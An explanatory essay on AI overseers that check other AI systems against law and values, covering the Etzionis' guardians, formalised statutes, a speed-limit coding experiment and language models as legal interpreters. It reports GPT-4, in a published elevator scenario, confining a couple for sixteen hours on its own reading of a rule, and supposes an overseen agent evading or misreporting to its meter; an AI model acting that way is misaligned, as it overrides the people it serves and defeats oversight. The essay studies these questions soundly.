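# Can an AI Overseer Interpret Law and Human Values?

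## What an AI overseer is asked to do

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges another AI system's actions against law, human values or expected effects, and can report or stop those actions. The system it watches, called the operational system, may drive a car, grant loans or run a set of pumps. The overseer needs a specification, which states the law, goals or values it should apply. A specification can be as narrow as one speed limit or as broad as everything the law requires and everything the owner cares about, and the difficulty of the overseer's task depends heavily on that breadth.

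The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called for "AI Guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. In human institutions, they argued, workers answer to supervisors and teachers to principals, and the upper layer corrects the lower one. They wanted AI programs to be layered in the same way, with some doing the work and others checking it. The University of Washington's computer science department, where Oren Etzioni was a professor, publicised the proposal that August in *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016). In March 2023, when more than 1,000 executives and researchers called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* recalled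 the proposal in *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023).

### Why people alone would not suffice

The Etzionis gave three reasons why people cannot do all of this checking themselves. One is that operational systems keep learning after release. A driverless car may notice that human drivers speed and start speeding too, so a test before sale cannot establish how the car will behave a year later, and no person can follow the changes in real time. This reason applies only to systems that keep learning in use. If the makers freeze a system between versions, they can learn much more from a test before release.

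Opacity is another reason given for using AI overseers. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), a law review article, adopts a distinction by Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, between three sources of opacity: a company or government may keep a program secret, the public may lack the training to understand it, or the program may be so large, or so much the product of machine learning, that its own programmers cannot follow it. The article gives the example of an imaginary bank that buys a lending program and forbids it to use race or any proxy for race, such as zip code. Rejected applicants then show a court that the program refused black applicants whose credit scores matched or beat those of white applicants it accepted. The court can find that discrimination occurred, but it cannot determine whether the bank secretly told the programmers to use race or the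 program picked up the pattern from its data. The difference matters because the law punishes deliberate wrongs more harshly. On the Etzionis' account, an expert witness would be of little help because no human being can determine the answer by examining the program.

The remaining reason is autonomy. The Etzionis meant that these systems respond to their surroundings without consulting anyone and may even depart from their programmers' guidelines. Their example was the automatic emergency brake. Drivers had complained that it stopped the car for no reason, or held it on a straight line while they tried to steer away. The brake is a weak example of a system departing from its guidelines, since stopping the car is roughly what its makers built it to do, but it does show a machine acting before any person can approve or refuse. A year later, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*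 (2017), the Etzionis put more emphasis on speed. They argued that if a child runs into the target area of an autonomous weapon, only another machine could call off the attack in time.

Speed is probably the best of these reasons for using an AI system as the overseer. Opacity is a weaker reason, because an overseer built by machine learning would be opaque too. *Eyes on AI* (2017), a reply to the Etzionis by a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, argues that learning systems are black boxes whose output can be biased and whose impact people cannot always control. It concludes that these systems need standards, testing and regulation on a scale that the Etzionis had played down. The Etzionis had anticipated the objection that overseers might share the faults of the systems they oversee. They answered that people would design overseers for a different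 purpose, and that overseers would earn good or bad reputations as human auditors do. That answer may address concerns about an overseer's motives, but it does not make the overseer's reasoning easier to understand. The Etzionis also wanted people to keep the final say and control of the off switch.

### The kinds of guardian

The proposal lists five kinds of guardian, and they have less in common than the shared name suggests.

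An interrogator finds out why something happened. In one of the Etzionis' examples, a company buys several hundred drones, and some of them crash. The cause might be sabotage by workers who oppose drones, a design flaw, or a flaw in the AI system that flies them. The Etzionis held that no human investigator could say for certain which. *Keeping AI Legal* adds the example of a bank whose program calls in a cancer patient's loan. The interrogator would establish whether the program used illegally obtained hospital records or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements, an inference that was legal at the time.

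An auditor reviews a body of decisions. Etzioni and Etzioni give the example of APACHE, software that helps hospitals choose treatments for patients in intensive care. Doctors may be formally free to disagree with the software but hesitate to do so in a litigious society, so hospitals will want someone to check its advice. The Etzionis would also have auditors test whether financial planning software steers users towards products in which its developers have a stake.

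A monitor accompanies the operational system. In a driverless car, for example, it makes sure that what the car learns from other drivers does not lead it to break the law. An enforcer goes further and applies sanctions. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer warns the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance.

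The ethics bot deals with values that the law leaves to personal choice. It infers a person's moral preferences from a record of their conduct and instructs their machines accordingly. For one owner, it might tell a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies, preferably green ones, and to donate yearly to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation.

The ethics bot rests on a division between values that society enforces through law, such as the bans on murder and theft, and values that it leaves to each person, such as giving to charity or donating an organ. Legislatures and courts decide which values the law enforces, but, as the Etzionis write in *Keeping AI Legal*, "There is no Supreme Court for ethics". Their later article, *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), acknowledges that a fair number of decisions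 involve both law and personal values. For example, the law requires a car to yield to pedestrians, but the owner's values, and so the ethics bot, determine how much room it leaves beyond the legal minimum. The article also describes ethics bots as a research agenda rather than an available product.

These jobs make very different demands. An interrogator or auditor examines past events, can take weeks to do it, and knows how things turned out. A monitor has to reach its verdict while there is still time to prevent the action. The enforcer in the Etzionis' example oversees a company, not an AI system. The ethics bot gives instructions and need not check whether anyone has followed them. An overseer that checked every action against law, values and long-run effects would have to work as fast as the monitor on subject matter as broad as the auditor's and the ethics bot's combined, which is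 much more than any single guardian on the list has to do.

The Etzionis spoke of verifying that operational systems "did not stray unduly" from their guidelines. They did not want tight control, which they thought would stifle useful systems. *Keeping AI Legal* adds that free societies do not seek full enforcement of the law, partly because nearly everyone breaks some law at some point. An overseer that reported every technical violation would therefore do its job badly, even if each report was correct.

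### From a proposed action to a verdict

The Etzionis described what overseers would do but left researchers to work out how. They suggested writing laws and values in formal terms, collecting legal and ethical dilemmas labeled with the desired outcomes for machine learning, and building systems that people can safely switch off. Whichever approach builders choose, an overseer that acts in advance has to go through roughly the same steps, and the monitor in the driverless car is the simplest example.

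An AI overseer receives a proposed action and its context, for example that a car is about to accelerate to 58 km/h on a certain road, at a certain hour, in certain traffic. The overseer finds the norms that apply, here the general speed limit for the road and perhaps a lower one near a school. It interprets them, which may mean deciding whether a limit "during school hours" applies on a public holiday. It predicts the action's effects, such as how fast the car will be going when it reaches the next sign. It then judges whether the action is permissible, and allows it, reports it to someone, or stops it.

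Any of these steps can go wrong, and an error in one carries into the later ones. If the car's map shows an old limit, the monitor's verdict will be wrong even if its reasoning is flawless. A wrong verdict is either a false alarm, which flags a permissible action (as the emergency brakes did when they stopped cars for no reason), or a miss, which lets an impermissible one through. The car's monitor should make few errors of either type, mainly because of the kind of norm it applies.

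### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a 50 km/h speed limit, fixes its test in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable speed", leaves the test to judgement. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, locates the difference in timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, typically when a court decides a case. Timing is separate from detail, as Kaplow also argued in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A speed limit that varies with the weather, the vehicle and the hour is complicated, but it is still a rule if all the limits are set before anyone drives.

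Rules typically take more effort to create than standards, as Kaplow argued, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards take more effort to use, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the court that later judges what they did. Rules also fit some situations poorly. For example, a limit of 50 km/h forbids harmless driving on an empty road and permits dangerous driving on ice.

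Timing matters more for an overseer than for a court. A judge applies "reasonable speed" after the accident, with a report of what happened. An overseer trying to prevent the accident must decide what the phrase means before any court has done so, either by predicting what a court would later decide or by settling on its own answer. When lawmakers write a rule such as a numerical speed limit, they do most of this work in advance, and the overseer only has to measure a speed and compare it with the limit. When they write a standard, they leave the work to the overseer, which must repeat it for each new set of facts.

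### An invented case: the farm and the aquifer

In this invented example, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out actions by itself) runs a farm's irrigation. In a dry summer, it proposes to pump more groundwater. The law allows "reasonable use" of groundwater, and the owner has asked the agent to "keep the farm healthy". The farm shares its aquifer, a layer of water-bearing ground, with its neighbours, and the aquifer refills slowly. An overseer receives the proposal before the agent increases the pumping.

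Its context is richer than the car's: soil moisture, the state of the crop, the weather forecast, the water level in the well and the record of past pumping. Even finding the norm takes some care. In American law, for instance, some jurisdictions have let landowners pump without limit, while others limit them to reasonable use that takes account of everyone else above the same supply. Here the law requires reasonable use, so the overseer has to interpret "reasonable", which might depend on the amount, the purpose, the season or the effect on the neighbours' wells. "Healthy" is no easier to interpret, since the owner may have meant this year's crop, the soil, the farm's finances, or a farm that can still draw water in twenty years.

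Prediction matters more here than in the driving example. Another week of heavy pumping may do no measurable harm, but ten summers of it, with the neighbours doing the same, could leave all of them short of water. Both norms depend on this forecast, because what happens to the water partly determines whether a use is reasonable and whether a farm is healthy. The Etzionis' division between legal and personal values also becomes hard to apply. The owner's wishes are supposed to govern only what the law leaves open, and it is unclear how much "reasonable use" leaves open.

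The overseer must still allow the pumping, report it to the owner, or stop it. A false alarm may ruin the crop, and missing a real problem may drain water that takes years to return. If the law had set an annual limit, the overseer could have answered the legal question by checking a water meter against the cap, but that would not have shown what the owner wanted or how much pumping the aquifer could bear.

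### Two claims about difficulty

The distance between the car and the farm gives rise to two separate claims about how hard an overseer is to build.

The generality claim is that full oversight requires general intelligence, the ability to do nearly any task that people do by thinking, at human level. Full oversight means being able to check any action against all the law that applies, what people want, and long-run effects on society and nature. The argument is that because an action may involve medicine, money, family life or hydrology, an overseer that could judge them all would have to understand nearly everything that people understand, and building one would be about as hard as building general intelligence itself. Computer scientists call such problems "AI-complete" because fully solving them would require or provide general intelligence. The term is informal and does not name a proven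 class of problems in the mathematical theory of computation.

The parity claim is that an overseer must be as capable as the system it oversees, because otherwise it could fail to understand what the system does or be outwitted by it. The Etzionis came close to this claim but did not adopt it. They wrote in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that guardians need not be more intelligent than the systems they oversee, only capable enough not to be outwitted, much as a simple circuit breaker protects a complicated house. In *Keeping AI Legal* they wrote that guardians will have to become smarter as operational programs improve. The two statements are consistent if a guardian can be less capable than the system it oversees, but the minimum ability it needs rises over time.

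Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the irrigation agent is a crude program, little more than a timer with a moisture sensor. Under the parity claim, its overseer needs very little capability. Under the generality claim, the overseer still needs general intelligence if it must weigh the law, the owner's wishes and the future of the aquifer without restriction. Now suppose the agent is highly capable and the overseer only has to enforce a fixed annual cap. This is not full oversight, so only the parity claim applies, because the agent might find a way to draw water that the meter never records.

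## Writing laws as computer rules

One way to give an overseer the law is to formalise it, which means rewriting the text as logic or code from which a computer can derive answers. The Etzionis suggested this as one way to build their guardians. It appeals to builders of overseers because people can read the rules before relying on them and can later trace a verdict back to the rules and facts behind it. Computer scientists have worked on formalising statutes since at least the 1970s, so they have a fair amount of experience with what goes wrong.

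### From a statute to an answer

In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen, into a computer program. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that the group chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no case law had yet built up around it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full translation has about 500 rules.

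The Act's first provision covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. A simplified version in logic looks like this, where "←" means "if", x and z stand for people, and d stands for a date:

```
becomes_citizen(x, d)   ← born_in_UK(x) and born_on(x, d)
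                          and d is on or after 1 January 1983
                          and qualifying_parent(x, d)

qualifying_parent(x, d) ← parent(z, x) and is_citizen(z, d)
qualifying_parent(x, d) ← parent(z, x) and settled_in_UK(z, d)

parent(z, x)            ← mother(z, x)
parent(z, x)            ← father(z, x)
```

The first rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The other rules define terms used in the first. Two rules with the same conclusion express an "or", since satisfying either is enough. The last two rules contain common knowledge that the Act assumes but a computer lacks.

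The program answers a question by starting from the conclusion and working backwards through the conditions, prompting the user for any fact it cannot derive. Sergot and colleagues give the example of Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, and ask whether he was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter needs a qualifying parent, so the program checks his father, William. William held the older citizenship "of the United Kingdom and Colonies" on the last day of 1982 and had the right to live in Britain, so a different section made him a British citizen when the Act took effect. Once the user has confirmed that Peter is alive and has not lost his citizenship, the program answers yes. It can also list the rules and facts behind each step, the kind of record an overseer would need to justify stopping an action.

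The translation took a lot of trial and error. A later section of the Act counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and another allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married. William could therefore count as Peter's parent on one date but not on an earlier one, so the translators had to revise every rule that mentioned parents. Like their original rules, the simplified version above doesn't allow for this change.

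The Act refers to "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining either. The translators left these phrases as conditions, so the program could give answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character," but somebody still has to judge Peter's character.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions. Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions by adding to the general rule the condition that no exception applies. The program treats this condition as met whenever it fails to prove an exception, which logicians call negation as failure. This is safe only if whatever the program cannot prove is false, which requires a complete list of exceptions and all the relevant facts. If the law permits an action unless an exception applies, an overseer that lacks the facts about the exception will let the action through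 and may miss a violation. An overseer that instead assumed the exception applied would raise false alarms.

The Act's rule on abandoned babies shows how this can go wrong. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It therefore concludes that the baby has none, treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, although the Act is meant to grant it. The translators fixed this by having the program treat the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for what happens if the parents are identified later and neither qualifies, which would remove the reason for the baby's citizenship.

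Exceptions work well within a single statute because its drafters say which provision gives way. Rules written by different people at different times may conflict without referring to each other. Suppose one rule limits cars to 50 km/h and another requires drivers to follow a police officer's orders, and an officer orders a driver to clear a junction at once. A programmer could add police orders to the speed rule as an exception, or could give the rules priorities so that the order outranks the limit. With priorities, the programmer doesn't have to revise old rules whenever a new one is added, but somebody has to set the priorities. Lawyers traditionally resolve such conflicts by preferring a higher authority to a lower one, a later law to an earlier one and a specific law to a general one. These tie-breakers can give different answers, as when a later general law conflicts with an earlier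 specific one.

### Ashby's ethics modules

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby (2020) proposes using priorities on a much larger scale. Autonomous machines would carry "ethics modules", each containing the machine-readable law on one subject in one jurisdiction. An official body would issue the modules and sign them cryptographically, so that a machine could detect a forged or altered one. The modules would work like device drivers, the programs a computer needs to use hardware such as a printer. A robot would need a valid module for local gun law to use a gun, and one for local traffic rules to drive. When it crossed a border, it would switch to another set of modules.

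Ashby would rank the rules within a module, and the modules themselves, so that national law might override state law. All of these rules would outrank the machine's own goals and could veto any action it was considering. The planning software could then generate any plan, because the modules would remove the unlawful ones. If the machine detected an invalid module or a violation, it would preserve the evidence, notify the manufacturer or the authorities and, if necessary, enter a safe mode. The part that applies the veto is in effect a built-in overseer, and the module is its specification.

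Ashby concludes from this that it is enough to remove the law's ambiguities and make machines obey it rigorously. He thinks machines don't need to resolve ethical dilemmas, because lawmakers can resolve them beforehand. For example, he writes that if lawmakers decided a runaway train should take the track that would lead to the fewest deaths, it would be trivial to encode their decision.

This view has some merit, because a legislature has a better claim than a car company to decide whom a machine should endanger. The nationality program is also mildly encouraging, since its translators found less imprecision than they had expected and could usually tell what the drafters meant.

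However, the train rule is much easier to write than to apply. The machine must estimate how many people are on each track and how many would die, and "fewest deaths" does not specify whether to compare the most likely outcomes or the worst ones. Lawmakers could specify that too, but then they would need to anticipate the next doubtful case. Kaplow described this burden of making rules, and Ashby's plan puts nearly all of it on the lawmakers.

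If a rule against endangering people has strict priority over everything else, even a tiny chance of injury outweighs any reason for making a journey, and the car can comply only by staying parked. Lawmakers might instead permit actions whose chance of causing injury is below some threshold, but the overseer would then need reliable estimates of those chances as well as clear rules.

One of Ashby's own examples also counts against the claim, because it shows that disambiguating the law is enough only if people do it correctly. A self-driving car in India hits a cow to avoid hitting a dog. The manufacturer might be liable for killing a sacred animal if the car had failed to load the Indian traffic module, but would not be if the car had loaded the right module and the authorities had given the rule against hitting cows too low a priority. Ashby uses the example to show how modules would help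 courts assign blame, and they probably would. But in the second case, the car killed the wrong animal while obeying an unambiguous law.

Ashby doubts that existing government bodies could encode the law in time, and suggests that a non-profit might start an open-source project to encode the most urgent parts. This raises the question of how much the people writing the code would end up deciding.

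### An experiment with speed limits

A speed limit is about as clear as a law can be. To test how clear that is, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and another colleague asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the experiment as Hartzog and Conti presented it at Stanford Law School.

The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a set of realistic speed limits that the researchers had constructed. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre says that the drive lasted about an hour and that the programmers did not collaborate. They had two weeks to write programs that would detect violations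 and issue mock tickets.

The researchers told one group of programmers to implement "the letter of the law". They gave another group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and explained it aloud. Robohub reports that the number of tickets varied among the programs even though everyone had exact data on the speeds and the limits. The researchers attributed the variation to legal interpretations that the programmers had to make, such as whether to punish every violation or to follow the intent of the law and tolerate minor ones. Some of the letter-of-the-law programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. When the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

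An invented example shows how such differences arise. A car drives for two minutes on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, and a sensor records its speed every ten seconds:

48, 52, 55, 53, 49, 51, 58, 62, 57, 50, 54, 47

Eight of the twelve readings are above 50. A program that treats each of them as an offence issues eight tickets. A program that treats an unbroken run of speeding as one offence issues three, because the car slows to the limit or below twice in between. If the program also requires thirty seconds of lawful driving before a new offence can begin, it issues one.

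Adding a tolerance changes the count again, and so does changing the sampling rate. The last column of the table shows what happens if the sensor records only every second value, starting with the first.

| Tolerance | What counts as one offence | Tickets, reading every 10 s | Tickets, reading every 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each reading over the limit | 8 | 4 |
| None | Each unbroken run | 3 | 2 |
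| 5 km/h | Each reading over 55 km/h | 3 | 2 |
| 5 km/h | Each unbroken run | 1 | 1 |
| 10 km/h | Each reading over 60 km/h | 1 | 0 |
| 10 km/h | Each unbroken run | 1 | 0 |

The same two minutes of driving can produce between zero and eight tickets, depending on the program, and a sensor that took a reading every second could raise the total to around eighty. The programs all use the correct speed limit, but they differ on questions that the sign leaves open because nobody had much reason to ask them when officers enforced the limit with speed guns.

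The experiment involved students and a single commute, so it cannot show how much professional programmers would disagree. It also gives Ashby some support, since the researchers thought an official specification and rigorous testing could limit the variation. But they warned against leaving the coding of law to third parties, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even details that look minor. On that view, volunteers on an open-source project would be making law, even if unintentionally.

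How much this matters to an overseer depends on its job. An enforcer that imposes fines has to count offences, while a monitor that only stops the car from speeding does not, though it still needs a sampling rate and a tolerance. Without a tolerance, it might brake every time the car drifted 1 km/h over the limit on a gentle slope. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires people to foresee different circumstances, whereas the law normally leaves room for discretion after the fact. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later argued that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency, partly as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. The Etzionis similarly remark that free societies do not seek full enforcement.

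Many traffic rules also concern the order and timing of events, which a comparison with a number cannot capture. Engineers who work on automated vehicles can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. For example, a rule that a car must restore a safe distance soon after another car cuts in might become:

```
always ( cut_in → within 3 seconds ( gap ≥ safe_gap ) )
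```

An overseer can check a planned manoeuvre against this formula before the car carries it out. The formula is also useful because it shows engineers which terms they still have to define. They have to define a safe gap, which depends on both cars' speeds and brakes, and decide how close a car must pull in before it has "cut in".

### Letting language models translate

Formalisation is slow because few people know both law and logic. Language models seem well suited to speeding it up because they can read and write both ordinary text and code. Wiles (2026) reports a small test of this idea in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

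Wiles used a logic that represents a norm as a pair, with conditions as the input and a conclusion as the output. This avoids a problem with logics built on true and false statements, which handle commands badly because a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false. The logic keeps obligations and permissions separate from the definitions they depend on, such as who counts as an employee. Much of the work is writing these definitions. The largest freely available collection of this type, which covers parts of the European Union's data protection law, has 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define terms.

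Wiles asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English sentences into this logic, using Wolfram Language, a programming language suited to manipulating symbols. He accepted all four results, one of them after several rounds of correction. While preparing the paper, he found that three were wrong, although the code ran and looked plausible.

One sentence required people who were not wearing a tie, or who were blond, to leave the room. GPT-4's program ordered everyone out, including Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond. Three of the four test cases involved people who did have to leave, so the tests looked fine at a glance. Another sentence required a manager's secretary to write down whatever the manager was obliged to do. The program never checked whether anyone was a manager, so it gave Laura an obligation, although GPT-4 had added a comment that she should have none because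 Dave was not a manager. The last faulty translation was of a sentence requiring a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so for a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station it would have calculated a distance of zero.

This was one session with one model, and Wiles was the only judge. Developers have since released much stronger models, which he expects to translate better, so the numbers are weak evidence of current error rates. The lesson about checking is more lasting, because the project's author missed the errors even though he had read the code and seen its outputs.

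Faithful translations are hard to check because they are hard to read. The fully formal version of the sentence about ties has to refer to people, times and several events, and Wiles says that no lawyer will ever write such a formula. GPT-4's version was easier to follow, partly because it left out time. So a lawyer may be able to read only the version that leaves out part of the meaning.

Human translators change the meaning too. Wiles wrote a three-sentence contract for Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog, and turned it into code by hand. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or its maker receives a poor rating. It must stay within 200 metres of the home, and it may use its taser. The code omits the poor rating and allows the taser only under an unspecified condition that is not in the contract. Restricting the taser is probably wise, but it changes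 the contract. Wiles acknowledges that the code cannot resolve conflicts between obligations, and that "stop" might mean warn, block or tackle.

He recommends that language models translate, formal systems check and people settle what remains. The formal system could be a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose the farm's overseer has this rule: "The farm may pump at most 400 cubic metres a day, unless the water authority has declared an emergency." A language model drafts the rule in logic, and people review it. When the irrigation agent proposes to pump 450 cubic metres, the overseer gives the solver the rule and the known facts, then adds the statement that the pumping is permitted. If this produces a contradiction, the rule forbids the pumping. The overseer also tries adding the statement that the pumping is forbidden instead,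 and if that produces a contradiction, the rule permits it.

If the overseer has no information about an emergency, neither statement produces a contradiction, so the solver leaves the case open. The overseer can then ask the water authority. A program that used negation as failure would have assumed there was no emergency and blocked the pumping. Leaving cases open avoids some wrong verdicts, but an overseer that does so too often is of little use, especially when there is nobody to ask in time.

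### What a proof guarantees

When a solver works correctly, its proof guarantees that the verdict follows from the rules and facts it received. The same inputs always lead to the same logical conclusion, and another program can check the steps. An operational system cannot change the solver's conclusion just by describing its plan in more attractive words, although the wording might still cause errors when a language model turns the description into facts.

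The guarantee also depends on the rules being consistent. If one rule permits a certain pumping rate and another forbids it, with no priority between them, the solver can prove both verdicts, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Builders need to search for such conflicts before they trust any proof.

No one can prove that the rules mean the same thing as the law. Sergot and colleagues compared a formalised statute to a set of axioms in mathematics. Mathematicians can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, but they can't justify the axioms themselves as rigorously. Testing helps, as long as the tests are sound. For the guard dog, Wiles originally wrote tests that reported failure even though the rules gave the right answers. GPT-4's faulty rule about ties appeared to pass most of its tests.

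A proof can also fail because it starts from wrong facts. Ashby mentions a neural network that mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man, and a proof could follow flawlessly from that false description. Tax software is perhaps the greatest success of formalised law, because its inputs are mostly numbers and its reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Wiles points out that illegal results still occur, mainly because people manipulate how events are recorded in the accounts, and rarely because the calculation is wrong. If the irrigation agent reports its own water use, the overseer's proof is only as reliable as that report, so the overseer should read the meter itself.

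Formalisation works well for the farm if the meter is accurate and the law sets a daily cap. But the actual law in the example sets a standard, "reasonable use". If the overseer treated that standard the way the Imperial College group treated "good character", it would conclude that the pumping is lawful if it is reasonable. It would still need a source outside its rules, such as earlier court decisions, to decide what counts as reasonable.

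## Reading legal texts with language models

A language model can try to decide what counts as "reasonable use" when a formalised statute leaves the term undefined. It can read the statute, earlier court decisions and a description of the farm, then give a verdict with reasons in ordinary English, without anyone translating the law into logic first. But nobody can check those reasons step by step, as they could check a solver's proof. The model's builders therefore have to judge it by its answers, and people disagree about the right answers to many legal questions.

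### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example of the problem in a 1958 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. A rule that bans vehicles from a public park plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge cannot decide from the word alone. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this property of language "open texture". Careful drafting can reduce open texture but not remove it, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee every case. For example, someone writing a park rule in 1958 would not have considered delivery drones.

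Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied in the same volume that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but most people would think the rule was meant for the man with the pillow.

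For an overseer, the dispute is about which cases need judgement. If Hart is right, it can apply the words directly in clear cases and use judgement only in the penumbra. If Fuller is right, it cannot tell from the words alone which cases are clear, since the truck looks like a clear case until someone asks what the rule is for. The difference rarely matters for speed limits, where the words and the purpose usually agree, but it matters a good deal for an overseer that has to recognise hard cases by itself.

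### What an interpreter has to settle

An overseer has to know which place's law applies before it can read that law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in the design of AI systems, says the relevant place could be where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. A legislature, a court, the developer or the user could make that choice. The survey suggests that a system could work out the jurisdiction from location data and contracts, then consult a regularly updated collection of that place's laws. It also calls for tests of how accurately systems can do this.

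If the irrigation agent runs on servers in one country and its developer is in another, neither location is likely to affect which law governs the pumping, because groundwater law mostly depends on where the land is. But if the aquifer extends under a state border, the pumping may lower wells in a state with different water law.

An overseer reading a legal text may meet phrases whose legal meaning differs from their everyday one. Someone without legal training might take "reasonable use" of groundwater to mean a fair share, but courts in several American states have historically read it to let landowners pump whatever their land can use without waste, even if a neighbour's well runs dry. In such a state, an overseer that relied on the everyday meaning would wrongly flag pumping that the courts allow.

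A statute's purpose may help in interpreting it, but it can have more than one. Some legislators may have wanted to help farms survive dry years, others to preserve the aquifer or to stop neighbours from suing each other. A vague phrase may have passed because it let each of them expect the result they wanted.

Precedent further narrows how the statute can be read. For example, a court might have let a farm save its orchard in a drought even though the neighbours' wells fell by a metre, and later stopped a bottling company whose pumping had dried up the wells nearby. Our farm's purpose is like the first farm's, but its effects may come to be like the bottling company's. The overseer mainly has to decide which resemblance matters. Finally, if the water authority issues a drought order, the overseer must decide whether it overrides the statute, perhaps by using lawyers' tie-breakers for conflicting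 rules.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight each of these steps deserves. Textualists put the words first, so a strict textualist might keep Fuller's memorial out of the park, while a purposivist would let it in because the law's aim matters more. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of method as a design decision that somebody has to make for an AI system. They think present systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgements needed to argue from precedent or general principles of justice, but expect them to improve.

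### Measuring disagreement over one rule

If nobody makes that design decision, the model still interprets the rule somehow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading, the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were, and a couple who seemed not to know this insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 closed the doors and did not move the elevator. In the published dialogue it was still holding the couple sixteen hours later, though by then it proposed telling the building's management. It had acknowledged that imprisonment could also be harm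 but ranked it below infection, and the wording of the law did not rule out that ranking.

The researchers wanted to find out how often readings diverge, so they took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models and rephrased them as rules for a chatbot's replies. Five open models acted as judges: two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3. They read real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the five most contested rules to 5,000.

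He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the judges think that a reply complies, the entropy is:

```
H = − p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.72 and a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.97. The researchers averaged this figure over all the conversations for each rule.

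For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges split 94% of the time on a rule that replies must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and related rights, and 21% of the time even on one of the least contested rules, about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion. The equality rule probably caused so much disagreement because most of the conversations had nothing to do with equality. A judge that reads the rule strictly will fail a recipe for not mentioning equal rights, while one that reads it loosely will pass any reply that does not deny them.

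Without instructions on how to read a rule, the models usually gave verdicts that matched a reading by purpose better than a literal one. This varied by rule: reading by purpose dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most of the models read a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism and sexism more narrowly. Explicitly telling a model to read narrowly or broadly reversed many of its verdicts, even though the rule and the conversation stayed the same.

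### Canons of interpretation as prompts

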